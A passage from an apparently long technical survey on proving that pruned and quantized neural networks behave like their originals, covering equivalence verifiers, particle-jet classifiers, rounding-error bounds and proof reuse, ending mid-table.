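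These methods tend to work less well on pruned networks than on quantized ones. When Li and Li tried to reuse parts of an old safety proof on compressed networks, quantization largely preserved which ReLUs were on and off, while pruning could disturb the similarity between neurons. Teuber and colleagues nevertheless left quantized networks out of their tests because none of the available equivalence tools properly accounts for rounding in the deployed network.

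### Newer verifiers: two networks, or two runs of one

Many recent papers use "relational verification" for any proof that involves more than one run of a network. Often all the runs use the same network, and the usual goal is then global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs in a large region produce similar outputs. For example, a cruise control network should not brake much harder because a sensor reading changed slightly.

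The calculation is closely related to the one above. With a single network, W₁ and W₂ are equal, so the term for changed weights disappears. The difference no longer has to start at zero, because the two inputs can differ. RaVeN, one of these single-network tools, starts with that input difference and multiplies it by each layer's weights. Its rule uses only one set of weights, so it cannot compare a pruned network with its original.

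*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a tool called SABRE. Instead of splitting the problem on an individual ReLU, as the earlier tool RABBit does, SABRE splits on the difference Δ between two paired neurons, treating the cases Δ < 0 and Δ > 0 separately. This tightens the bounds but does not make them exact. Even when Δ is known to be positive, the output difference can be anything from 0 to Δ, so SABRE can fail to prove a true statement however often it splits. On 817 problems, which included ACAS Xu and several image classifiers, it solved more than methods that split individual ReLUs, and took less time. The idea does not require the two runs to have equal weights, so it might also help VeryDiff, which currently splits only inputs.

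Proofs about one network can complement proofs about two. Suppose f and g are ε-equivalent, and a single-network tool has shown that g's output changes by at most δ when its input changes by at most r. Then for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ in the region that differ by at most r,

‖f(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − g(x₁)‖ + ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ ε + δ.

This is the kind of guarantee that a feedback loop needs.

Several other recent methods do compare two networks. *SimCert* compares a compressed network with its original but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* compares classifiers' decisions with those of their pruned, quantized and distilled copies, on images as well as recordings of epilepsy and irregular heartbeats.

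*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) verifies the robustness of a pruned network and transfers the result to the original. It uses a pruned network because a network has to be small to fit on an Ising solver, a machine or program that searches for the lowest-energy state of many interacting two-valued units. The transfer applies the 2ε rule with τ as the bound on the difference between the two networks, so the original is robust wherever the pruned network's lead exceeds 2τ. The theorem takes τ as given. Test images can only give a lower bound on τ, so the transfer is a proof only if someone has first proved an upper bound on the difference.

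## Particle-jet classifiers: proving that the chosen class stays the same

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons collide 40 million times a second, and the two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, produce hundreds of terabytes of data per second. This is too much to store, so a system called the trigger picks out the collisions worth keeping. Its first stage has a few microseconds to decide whether to permanently discard a collision, and it runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure for one task.

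Many collisions produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and it helps to know what kind of particle started a jet. In *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics*, Duarte, Han and colleagues (2018) trained a network to sort jets into five classes by origin: quark, gluon, W boson, Z boson and top quark. They pruned away 70% of its parameters with hardly any loss in performance. This cut the number of multiplier circuits from 3,329 to 954, but the running time stayed at 75 nanoseconds because the pruned network had as many layers as before. A network that needs more multipliers than its chip has must use each one several times, which takes longer, so pruning can still help to meet the time limit.

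The collider's upgrade will raise the number of simultaneous proton collisions from 40–80 to 140–200, according to *Sub-microsecond Transformers for Jet Tagging on FPGAs* (2025). *Towards Tensor Network Models for Low-Latency Jet Tagging on FPGAs* (2026) lists pruning and quantization among the ways to make jet classifiers fit the new trigger. In *Advancing the CMS Level-1 Trigger*, Schaefer, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a small quantized network that sorts jets into eight classes in 234 nanoseconds. Jet reconstruction and classification together take 1.011 microseconds, slightly over the 1-microsecond target.

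Teuber and colleagues turned the five-class task into a benchmark for equivalence. They trained four networks with 40 to 160 ReLUs, each classifying about 75% of jets correctly. They then removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained briefly, which gave 40 compressed networks.

Test accuracy alone cannot show that a compressed network chooses the same classes as its reference. Two networks that each classify 75% of jets correctly could disagree on half of them if they misclassify different jets.

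### Pruning moves the boundaries

Take a classifier with one input x between −1 and 1 and two classes, W and Z. The reference network gives W the score 3x and Z the score 0, so it chooses W when x is positive. If pruning changes the W score to 3x − 0.6, the compressed network chooses W only when x is above 0.2, and the two networks disagree when x is between 0 and 0.2.

No score has changed by more than 0.6, so the networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.6. A smaller change would narrow the strip of disagreement without removing it. With a W score of 3x − 0.06, the networks would still disagree for x between 0 and 0.02. Large regions usually contain boundaries between classes, and pruning nearly always moves those boundaries at least slightly. Teuber and colleagues therefore consider Top-1 equivalence on large regions "typically impossible" to prove.

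### Searching for a change of class

To test Top-1 equivalence, the verifier takes each pair of classes k and j and asks how far j can get ahead of k in the compressed network while the reference still prefers k:

maximize g_j(x) − g_k(x) over all x in X with f_k(x) − f_l(x) ≥ t for every other class l.

For ordinary Top-1 equivalence, t is 0. If the maximum is 0 or less for every pair, no input changes class, apart from possible ties.

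VeryDiff solves an approximate version of this problem, which replaces the two networks' outputs and the difference between them with its three zonotopes. The variables are the zonotopes' noise terms, and an added constraint requires the reference network's outputs to equal the compressed network's outputs plus the difference. This version is linear, so a standard solver can find the maximum. If the maximum is positive, VeryDiff checks whether the input the solver found is a real counterexample, and splits the region if it isn't.

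In the example, let k be W and j be Z. The verifier maximizes 0.6 − 3x subject to 3x ≥ 0, and the maximum is 0.6, at x = 0. W and Z tie there in the reference, but the change is clear at x = 0.1, where W leads by 0.3 in the reference and trails by 0.3 in the compressed network.

One might expect difference bounds to help with this search as much as they helped with ε-equivalence. Suppose the verifier has proved that compression reduces k's lead over j by at most D. If k leads by at least t in the reference, then in the compressed network it leads by at least

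t − D.

With t = 0 this is −D, which never rules out a change of class, however small D is. The test sets the same threshold for both networks, so it allows no loss of lead.

The experimental results support this. On pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence for 885 queries with difference bounds and 895 without them. On classifiers that were also retrained, it proved 1,401 with the bounds and 1,433 without them. Computing the bounds took time that VeryDiff could have used to split the region.

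Teuber and colleagues slightly overstate this by calling it a fundamental limitation of differential verification. If the reference's lead stays above D throughout a region, the difference bound proves that the class cannot change there. The limitation applies when the region reaches a decision boundary.

### Requiring a confident reference

Making t larger than D fixes this by limiting the check to inputs where the reference has a clear lead. Any positive t is mathematically valid, but a lead of 2 or 3 is hard for a user to interpret, so Teuber and colleagues set t through the network's confidence instead.

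They took this idea from Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), who wanted to prove robustness across a network's whole input space in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. A network that assigns more than one class must switch classes somewhere, so requiring every pair of neighboring inputs to have the same class would rule out every useful classifier. Athavale and colleagues require the same class only if the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. They proved this property for a credit-risk network at confidences above 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7.

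A classifier's confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which turns its scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1. The share of class k is

e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)),

and the confidence is the largest share. If class k has a share of at least δ, all its rivals together have at most 1 − δ, and so does each rival alone. The share of k is therefore at least δ/(1 − δ) times that of any rival j. The ratio of the two shares is e^(z_k − z_j), so taking logarithms gives

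z_k − z_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

Two networks are δ-Top-1 equivalent on a region if they choose the same class wherever the reference network's confidence is at least δ. To prove this equivalence, the verifier runs the same search with t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, the ratio δ/(1 − δ) is 9, so the lead t is ln 9, or about 2.20.

In the example, the reference network's confidence in W is at least 0.9 when 3x ≥ 2.20, so x must be at least 0.73. In the compressed network, the Z score minus the W score is then at most 0.6 − 2.20 = −1.60, so W still wins. Compression also cannot change the class from Z to W, because it lowered the W score. The networks are therefore 0.9-Top-1 equivalent on the whole region, although they are not Top-1 equivalent. The 2ε rule implies that any two networks whose scores differ by at most 1.09 are 0.9-Top-1 equivalent.

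With more than two classes, the search covers slightly more inputs than necessary. For example, a class whose score exceeds each of four others by 2.20 passes the test for δ = 0.9, even though its softmax probability is only 9/(9 + 4), or about 0.69.

| Confidence δ | Required lead | Lowest confidence the search includes, with five classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.96 |
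| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.996 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 16.12 | 0.9999996 |

Proofs remain sound because the search includes every input it should. The extra inputs can produce spurious counterexamples, where the reference's confidence is below δ. This approximation is tighter than that of Athavale and colleagues, whose error does not shrink as δ rises. With five classes and δ = 0.99, their method would have to include inputs with confidence as low as about 0.66.

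### What VeryDiff proved about the jet networks

Each input region is a box in which each of the 16 inputs can vary by up to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations from its average. Combining these five box sizes with 40 networks and eight values of δ, from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷, gives 1,600 queries, each with a ten-minute time limit.

Of the 1,600 cases, VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427, proved 77 and left 96 unsettled, including ten where it found only spurious counterexamples. Some of the 77 proofs follow from others, because a proof at one δ also holds at every higher δ and on every smaller box.

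Many of the counterexamples probably come from networks that lost much of their accuracy when they were compressed. Of the 40 compressed networks, 17 had accuracies between 33% and 57%, while the other 23 stayed within about one percentage point of the originals. A network whose accuracy falls from 75% to 35% must disagree with its original on at least 40% of the test jets.

The general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18 queries. On the queries both tools proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5. α,β-CROWN again ran without a GPU, so the factor reflects this setup more than the two methods.

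Difference bounds explain little of the gap between VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN in the number of proofs. Without them, VeryDiff still proved 73 queries, four times as many as α,β-CROWN. They mainly improved speed at moderate thresholds, by a factor of up to 677 at δ = 0.99. For one lightly pruned network, VeryDiff proved 0.9-Top-1 equivalence in 300 seconds with difference bounds, but without them it timed out after ten minutes, having covered 19% of the input region. At δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷ the advantage disappeared, and VeryDiff proved three queries at that threshold only without difference bounds.

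α,β-CROWN proved something about only ten of the 40 networks. For seven of these, VeryDiff proved equivalence at a lower δ, which is a stronger result. For the other three, neither tool got below δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. That covers only inputs where the reference considers its class ten million times as likely as any other, and Teuber and colleagues rightly call it an "extremely limited guarantee".

Proofs were more common on an easier task, classifying rice grains into two varieties from seven measurements. The confidence test is exact when there are only two classes. VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 queries about networks that were only pruned, and 347 of 1,152 queries about networks that were also retrained.

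### Inputs outside the guarantee

δ-Top-1 equivalence allows the compressed network to do anything where the reference's confidence is below δ. For jets this is a substantial gap. If the reference were perfectly calibrated, meaning that it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and so on, its average confidence would equal its accuracy of 75%. Its confidence cannot be below 20% with five classes, so at most 79% of jets could reach 0.9, and at least a fifth would fall outside the guarantee. The real share may well be larger, because quark and gluon jets are notoriously hard to tell apart.

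The guarantee can even be empty. If we restrict the example to x between −0.5 and 0.5, the reference's lead never exceeds 1.5 and its confidence never exceeds 0.82. Every compressed network is then 0.9-Top-1 equivalent to it, including one that classifies every input as W. An easy safeguard is to run the reference on real data and count how many inputs reach confidence δ. Any claim of δ-Top-1 equivalence should include this count.

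The compressed network also repeats the reference network's confident mistakes. Teuber and colleagues reply that they trust the reference network, including its confidence, and point to training methods that improve calibration.

This is a fair answer for the chosen class, but trusting the confidence needs further justification. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves every decision, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged but makes the network far more confident. In the example, the reference would then reach 0.9 at x = 0.08, where the compressed network outputs Z, and the guarantee would fail. Validating only the reference's accuracy therefore gives no reason to trust its confidence.

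The condition concerns the reference network's confidence, but only the compressed network runs in the trigger, so nobody can tell at that moment whether the guarantee covers a particular jet. A bound D on how much the lead can differ between the two networks would help. If the compressed network's top class leads every other class by at least 2.20 + D, it leads by at least 2.20 in the reference network, so the guarantee covers the jet.

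### Which safety properties carry over

If the reference network never chooses class k on a region P, and the compressed network is Top-1 equivalent to it on P, then the compressed network never chooses k there either. Unlike ε-equivalence, this requires no margin. The same holds for any property that depends only on the chosen class, including local robustness.

Agreement on the chosen class does not preserve properties that depend on anything else about the scores. For ACAS Xu, where the advisory with the lowest score wins, such agreement would preserve property 3, which forbids choosing "clear of conflict". It would not preserve property 1, which limits a score, or property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score.

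If the reference never chooses class k on a set of inputs P, δ-Top-1 equivalence guarantees the same for the compressed network only on the part of P where the reference's confidence is at least δ. In the example, suppose P is the set of inputs from 0.05 to 1. The reference never chooses Z on P, but the compressed network, which is 0.9-Top-1 equivalent to it, chooses Z at x = 0.1.

Carrying the property over to all of P also requires a proof that the reference is confident throughout P. With five classes, a lead of ln 36, or about 3.58, over every other class guarantees a confidence of 0.9. A lead of 2.20 is enough if the equivalence proof comes from VeryDiff, because its search covers every input with that lead. If the reference is not confident on some inputs in P, checking the compressed network against the property directly is simpler.

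### Small balls and large boxes

Most equivalence proofs for image classifiers cover small balls around chosen pictures, which avoids most of the problems at class boundaries. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues criticize such balls as overfitted specifications that cover almost nothing beyond the data at hand. They measured the distance between handwritten digits as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two pictures of the same digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Balls of that size around all the training pictures would contain none of the test pictures. Larger balls would not solve this, because Geng and colleagues found a misclassified input only 0.2 from a training picture, closer than a real test picture of the same digit.

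One proposal is to describe a class by which neurons are on, and which are off, for at least 99% of its training pictures. For the digit 1, there is a proof that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1, and 84% of the test pictures of a 1 have the pattern.

The objection is less damaging to robustness proofs, which are meant to rule out small disturbances that change the answer. It is serious for a compressed network that will receive new inputs, because agreement around 100 pictures does not guarantee agreement on others. Like an activation pattern, a confidence threshold addresses this by using the network itself to pick out a large set of inputs. Both methods depend on the network having learned something sensible.

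Boxes can also be too small. If the 16 jet measurements were independent and normally distributed, a box extending one standard deviation either side of the mean would contain only 0.2% of jets, while one extending three would contain 96%. The real measurements are strongly correlated, so the smaller box probably contains more than 0.2%. Correlation also means the largest box includes many combinations of measurements that no jet produces. A proof that covers these combinations still holds for real jets, but a counterexample among them may be irrelevant to the trigger, so a physicist would have to check whether such a jet could exist.

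Duarte and colleagues' pruned network uses 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic with steps of 1/1024, so its scores differ slightly from the scores in a proof, which assumes real-number arithmetic. Schaefer and colleagues found that their network performed the same on the chip as in software simulation, but they tested this only on simulated collisions. A lead of 2.20 leaves room for some rounding error, but that error must first be bounded.

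## Quantized networks: bounding the error that rounding adds

A chip that works in integers stores each real number x as a whole number of small steps. If the format has F bits for the fraction, the step is 2⁻ᶠ and the stored integer is

clamp(round(2ᶠ · x), lowest, highest),

where the total number of bits sets the lowest and highest values. Dividing the integer by 2ᶠ gives the value that the network actually uses.

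With four bits, two of them fractional, the step is 0.25 and signed integers run from −8 to 7. A weight of 1.2 is 4.8 steps, which rounds to 5, so the network uses 1.25. A weight of 2.6 is 10.4 steps, which rounds to 10. That is above the maximum, so it is clamped to 7 and the network uses 1.75. Rounding changes a number by at most half a step, but clamping can change it by much more.

### Why the integer network is a different function

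If a developer rounds only the weights and biases, the result is still a ReLU network, which the verifiers described so far can handle. Many chips also round the values that pass between layers. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) reports that Tesla's self-driving chip stores all of a network's data as 8-bit integers. With this extra rounding, each hidden neuron computes a step function instead of a line with one bend. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) therefore treats the real-valued, floating-point and integer versions of a network as different functions with the same parameters.

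A small network from the QEBVerif paper shows the effect. It has two inputs, each an integer from 0 to 15. The original divides them by 15. The integer version divides by 16, which is cheaper in binary. For the inputs 9 and 6, the original computes

1.2 · 0.6 − 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.64

in its first hidden neuron. The second is inactive, and the output is 0.3 · 0.64 = 0.192. The integer version has weights in steps of 0.25 and computes

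1.25 · 0.5625 − 0.25 · 0.375 = 0.609,

which it rounds to 0.5. Its output is 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.125.

The two outputs differ by 0.067, the largest difference for any input within one step of (9, 6). If the hidden values were not rounded, the largest difference would be 0.044. A proof of ε-equivalence with ε = 0.05 would therefore hold for a version that rounds only the weights, but not for the network on the chip.

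### QEBVerif: difference bounds, then optimization

QEBVerif bounds the difference between a network and its integer version in two stages. The first works layer by layer, like the differential methods for pruned networks. Let Δ be the integer network's values minus the original's, x the original's values, and W̃ and b̃ the rounded weights and biases. Before the activation, the new difference is

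W̃Δ + (W̃ − W)x + (b̃ − b) ± half a step.

Only the last term is new. Here Δ does not start at zero, because one network divides its inputs by 15 and the other by 16. The activation step has 18 combinations of neuron states, compared with nine for two ReLU networks, because a neuron in the integer network can also reach its upper clamp.

For all inputs within three steps of (9, 6), the first stage bounds the difference at the first hidden neuron between −0.194 and 0.133, and the rounding term accounts for about three quarters of that width. It bounds the output difference between −0.245 and 0.118. The region contains only 49 inputs, and running both networks on all of them shows that the output difference actually ranges from −0.152 to 0.002. So the first stage can prove a tolerance of 0.25 but not one of 0.2, although 0.2 also holds.

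The second stage settles such cases with a mixed-integer linear program, much like MILPEquiv. To represent the rounding of a value a, the program adds a whole-number variable n with

a − 0.5 ≤ n ≤ a + 0.5.

The solver then looks for an input at which the two outputs differ by ε or more. Zhang and colleagues add the difference bounds from the first stage as constraints.

The tests covered 2,700 queries about one ACAS Xu network and four digit classifiers, each quantized to 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, with a time limit of one hour per query. The first stage alone proved 60% of the queries. Adding the optimization settled 86%, and the extra constraints raised this to 89%.

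These figures are for a symbolic variant of the first stage, which expresses each bound in terms of the network's inputs. This variant works poorly with few bits. Of 25 ACAS Xu queries with small regions, it proved all at ten bits but none at four. Subtracting separately computed output ranges proved none at ten bits and 15 at four. Coarse rounding adds a large error at every neuron, and this error grows from layer to layer. The separate ranges grow less because clamping limits the integer network's hidden values.

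For ACAS Xu, it is simpler to test every input. QEBVerif's regions contain only integer inputs, so a region that extends 13 steps either side of its center in each of the five dimensions has 27⁵ inputs, or about 14 million. A computer can run both networks on all of them in minutes and find the exact largest difference, much as Bak and Tran ran the ACAS Xu networks once per grid cell. At this radius, with six-bit quantization, QEBVerif settled 8 of 25 queries. Testing every input is infeasible for 784-pixel images, so they do need the optimization.

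### Rounding and clamping in one step

The zonotope method of Debbas and colleagues encloses the whole staircase in one slanted band, as the standard rule does for a ReLU, and so adds only one noise term per neuron. Approximating the rounding first and then the clamping would add two.

The band depends on where the neuron's input range [l, u] lies, measured in steps:

- If every value in the range gives the same integer, the output is constant and needs no noise term.
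- If the range crosses a rounding threshold but stays between the clamps, the band is x ± 0.5.
- If the range begins below −0.5 and ends between the clamps, the slope is λ = r/(r − l − 0.5), where r is u rounded, and the band is λx + λ(−l − 0.5)/2 ± λ(−l + 0.5)/2.

Similar formulas apply to ranges that cross the upper clamp or both clamps. Debbas and colleagues prove that no slanted band around the staircase is narrower.

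Take the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, and round its hidden values to steps of 0.25. (The weights are exact in this format, and we leave the input unrounded.) Each neuron's range is −4 to 4 steps, so λ = 4/7.5, or about 0.533. Converted back to ordinary units, the first neuron's band is

0.533x + 0.233 ± 0.3.

Without rounding it was 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25, so rounding makes the noise term a fifth larger.

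The method sends a zonotope through each network and subtracts the results at the end. The two zonotopes share no noise terms, not even for the input. On this example, the integer version's output lies between −0.133 and 1.067 and the original's between 0 and 1, so the bounds on the difference are −1.133 and 1.067. The true difference is never more than half a step, or 0.125. Separate zonotopes also gave loose bounds on pruned networks. Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the input's noise terms, but the average width of their bounds barely changed.

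A version that needs more computation constrains each rounded value to lie between the lowest and highest integers it can reach, then solves two linear programs per output. The table shows the average width of the error bounds on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, with the radius in steps of 1/256.

| Radius | Plain zonotope | With constraints | QEBVerif's symbolic first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
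| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

At the two smallest radii, the constrained version's bounds are roughly 70 to 85% narrower than those of the older symbolic method, but from radius 13 the symbolic method's bounds are narrower. The symbolic method took 0.56 seconds on average and the constrained version 0.38. The plain version took about 2 milliseconds, nearly 300 times faster than the symbolic method, and its bounds are also narrower than the symbolic method's at the two smallest radii.

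Most of the gain occurs when quantization is coarse. At radius 6 with six bits, the constrained version's average width is 5.1 and the symbolic method's is 34.3. With ten bits the widths are 3.7 and 2.8, so the symbolic method's bounds are slightly tighter. All the tests use regions around a single input point and omit QEBVerif's optimization stage.

At large radii, the width of the bounds is a poor measure of rounding error. At radius 19, going from six to ten bits makes the steps sixteen times finer but changes the zonotope widths by less than 0.3%, so nearly all of that width must come from the approximation.

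### What an error bound must be compared with

The transfer rule applies here too, so a developer has to compare the error bound with the original network's margin on the same region. For the two-neuron network, the margin is 0.05 and steps of 0.25 give an error of up to 0.125, so the rule can't establish whether the integer network is safe. Four fractional bits reduce the maximum error to 0.031, and the rule then proves the integer network safe. The developer can therefore use the margin to work out how many bits are enough.

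It may require more bits than necessary. With two fractional bits, the integer network can output only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so it is already safe.

The bounds in the table are mostly too wide for this purpose. The loosest tolerance that Zhang and colleagues tried on ACAS Xu was 0.4, which allows a total width of 0.8, but even at radius 3 the best average width is 1.4.

For classifiers, QEBVerif's standard query checks the error bound only for the score of the class that the original network predicts. Even if that score falls by at most 1, another class's score could rise by 5 and overtake it. Applying the 2ε rule therefore requires a bound for every score.

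QEBVerif also gives both networks the same integer input, so its bound leaves out the error from rounding the sensor reading. To cover that error, the user has to add the most that the original network's output can change when its input moves by up to half a quantization step. The zonotope method already includes this error, because it lets the original network's input take any real value in the region.

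### Checking the integer network directly

The other route proves the safety property directly for the integer network, without using the reference network. A bit-exact encoding represents each stored number as a row of bits and each addition, multiplication, rounding and clamping as logical operations on those bits. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles formulas about numbers and rows of bits, then searches for an input that violates the property. If none exists, the property holds for the function the chip computes, provided the encoding follows the chip's rounding rules. The verifier normally has to build this proof from scratch, unless it can reuse parts of the original network's proof.

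Early work covered networks with one-bit weights. In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner became the first to verify networks with several bits per number, according to Zhang and colleagues. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić then sped up the SMT approach in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). By 2022, two methods based on integer optimization had outperformed it.

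The technical report also shows that checking a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the output condition may be any formula in a certain logic of bit vectors. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that it contains much harder problems than NP does. So verification can be harder for integer networks than for real-valued ones, even though integer networks take fewer resources to run.

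The result depends on how much the output condition can express. For a condition such as "the output is at most 1.05", finding a violation is still in NP, as it is for ReLU networks.

Scale is still the main obstacle. In 2026, Debbas and colleagues wrote that exact methods need a lot of computation and "struggle to scale", but they did not measure any, and the methods they cite date from 2021 to 2024. Research has also moved on to new questions; *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers attackers who change individual bits of a network. Quantized language models are far too large for any of these exact methods, which leaves statistical comparison.

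### More bits are not always safer

It would be convenient if a property that holds at 8 bits also held at 10. Giacobbe and colleagues found in 2020 that robustness need not change steadily with the number of bits, and the two-neuron network shows why. Take the version with weights 1.04 and −1.04, whose highest output is 1.04, and round its weights and hidden values:

| Fractional bits | Size of the stored weights | Highest output | Output at most 1.05? |
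|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | holds |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | holds |
| 4 | 1.0625 | 1.0625 | violated |
| 5 | 1.03125 | 1.03125 | holds |
| 6 | 1.046875 | 1.046875 | holds |

Each extra bit halves the largest possible rounding error, but it may also make the weight round up instead of down. With four bits, the weight rounds up past the limit.

In trained networks too, a property that holds at one bit width can fail at a higher one, so each format needs its own proof. Manino's *A Tale of Two Oracles* gives verdicts for ten properties of a network that classifies iris flowers. Several properties hold at 6 bits, fail at 7 and hold again at 8. One still fails at 31 bits and holds at 32.

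Zhang and colleagues nevertheless suspect that networks with fewer bits tend to be less robust. They compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of one digit classifier on inputs close to each of 30 images, and the 8-bit version was robust more often and had smaller errors. A rough tendency is plausible, since four bits are very coarse. But two formats of one network are too few to establish a trend, and even with an established trend, a particular format would still need its own proof.

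### Using counterexamples to choose the bit widths

So far the developer has chosen the format first and checked it afterwards. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, combine the two steps. Their tool chooses a number of bits for each layer as follows:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest total number of bits with which the quantized network chooses the same class as the original on a stored list of inputs.
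2. A verifier searches regions around selected inputs for a point where the two networks choose different classes.
3. If there is no such point, the tool returns the network. If the verifier finds one, the tool adds it to the list and goes back to step 1.

Suppose a reference network gives class W the score 1.2x − 0.3 and class Z the score 0, so it chooses W when x is above 0.25. We want the quantized network to agree with it for x from −0.5 to 0.1, where the reference chooses Z, and from 0.4 to 1, where it chooses W. The list starts with the midpoints of these ranges, −0.2 and 0.7. For simplicity, both parameters have the same number of fractional bits.

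| Round | Fractional bits | Rounded W score | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x | counterexample at x = 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | x − 0.5 | counterexample at x = 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.25x − 0.25 | proved on both regions |

In round 1, zero fractional bits give the right class at both midpoints, but at x = 0.1 the rounded network outputs W. Adding 0.1 to the stored inputs rules out zero bits, so the search tries one bit, which gives the right class at all three stored inputs but fails at 0.4. Two bits pass every test, and the verifier then proves that the two networks agree on both regions. They still disagree between 0.2 and 0.25, which is outside both regions.

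In experiments, CEG4N found widths of 5 to 14 bits per layer for five ACAS Xu networks and 2 to 4 bits for small classifiers of flowers, seeds and digits. In every completed run, the verifier proved the first proposal, so the experiments didn't test how well the tool learns from counterexamples.

A local equivalence proof may cover just a small part of the input space. The flower classifier's proof covered only the neighborhoods of three flowers. Despite the proof, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3%, so the predicted class changed for at least one in ten test flowers.

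Matos and colleagues also tested a modified version of GPFQ, a quantization method that gives no equivalence guarantee. Its accuracy on the flowers was only 23.3%. On the smaller digit classifier, it lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, while CEG4N lost 5.3. The journal version, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (2023), reports up to 163% better accuracy than other techniques. Relative figures like this become large when the other technique performs badly, as GPFQ did on the flowers.

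CEG4N rounds only weights and biases and computes everything else in double precision. Its proofs therefore do not cover a chip that also rounds the values between layers.

When all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, the verifier ran for hours and timed out. CEG4N treats this as a failure and stops. Unlike a counterexample, a timeout adds no constraint to the search, so another round could propose the same widths. A timeout also isn't evidence that the network needs more bits, since the verifier had already succeeded with the same widths for both digit classifiers when at most ten pixels could vary. A developer can keep that weaker guarantee, choose smaller regions or try a faster verifier.

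## Rechecking a safety property after compression by reusing the old proof

A developer who has proved a safety property of the reference network can prove it for the compressed network directly, using the old proof only to guide which cases to check and in what order. The verifier never compares the two networks' outputs, so the developer doesn't have to choose a tolerance ε, and the reference network doesn't have to satisfy the property by any particular margin.

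### A proof as a tree of contradictions

A branch-and-bound proof that splits on neurons is a tree. Each branch assumes that certain ReLUs are on or off and ends in a contradiction, which shows that no counterexample fits those assumptions.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x). Its output is y = a − b, and the property is that y never exceeds 0.1. This is true, since y is 0 for negative x and −x for positive x. The usual approximation is too loose to show it, because at x = 0 it allows a to be 0.5 while b is 0. Suppose the verifier splits on b, then on a, and keeps the bounds it computed at the start:

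| b | a | Why y cannot exceed 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | y = x − 2x = −x, and x is not negative |
| on | off | x must be 0, so y = 0 |
| off | on | x must be 0, so y = 0 |
| off | off | both neurons output 0 |

Half of these assumptions are unnecessary, because the state of a alone is enough for a contradiction in every branch. If a is on, then a = x, and b is at least 2x whatever its state, so y is at most −x. If a is off, y is at most 0 because b is never negative.

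An unsatisfiable core is a set of assumptions that is enough to produce a contradiction. It is minimal if removing any one assumption would eliminate the contradiction. A branch can contain several minimal cores of different sizes, so a minimal core is not necessarily the smallest one. In the example, the four branches reduce to two minimal cores, "a is on" and "a is off".

### Retesting the cores

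MUC-G4, the tool by Li and Li, extracts a minimal core whenever it closes a branch, and skips later branches that contain the same core. It then uses the stored cores to check the compressed network. If the reference satisfied the property, it proceeds as follows:

1. Check any branches that the old search left unfinished.
2. Retest each core with the compressed network's weights. If the contradiction remains, every branch containing that core is closed.
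3. If a core fails, search the branches that contain it, splitting on more neurons where necessary.
4. Report a violation if the search finds a counterexample, and a proof if every branch closes.

This covers every case because each combination of on and off states contains at least one of the old cores or belongs to an unfinished branch.

Suppose quantization changes the example to a = ReLU(1.1x) and b = ReLU(1.9x). If a is on, y is at most 1.1x − 1.9x = −0.8x, which is not positive. If a is off, y is at most 0. Both cores hold, so the quantized network is safe. The transfer rule could not have shown this, because the two networks differ by 0.2 at x = 1 and the reference's margin is 0.1.

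If pruning removes b instead, the core "a is off" still holds, but "a is on" fails because y can now be as high as 1. MUC-G4 then searches only the cases where a is on and finds a counterexample such as x = 1. In larger networks, a failed core does not prove a violation, since one more assumption may restore the contradiction.

If the reference network violated the property, MUC-G4 starts with the old counterexample and the branch that contained it, because the compressed network may well fail on the same input or a nearby one. If that branch contains no counterexample, the tool searches the unfinished branches, nearest first, and then retests the cores.

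### How many cores survive compression

Li and Li tested quantization on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with properties 1 and 2. For pruning, they trained eight small digit classifiers, removed 20% of the connections and checked robustness around four images, which gave 32 queries.

| | Quantized ACAS Xu | Pruned digit classifiers |
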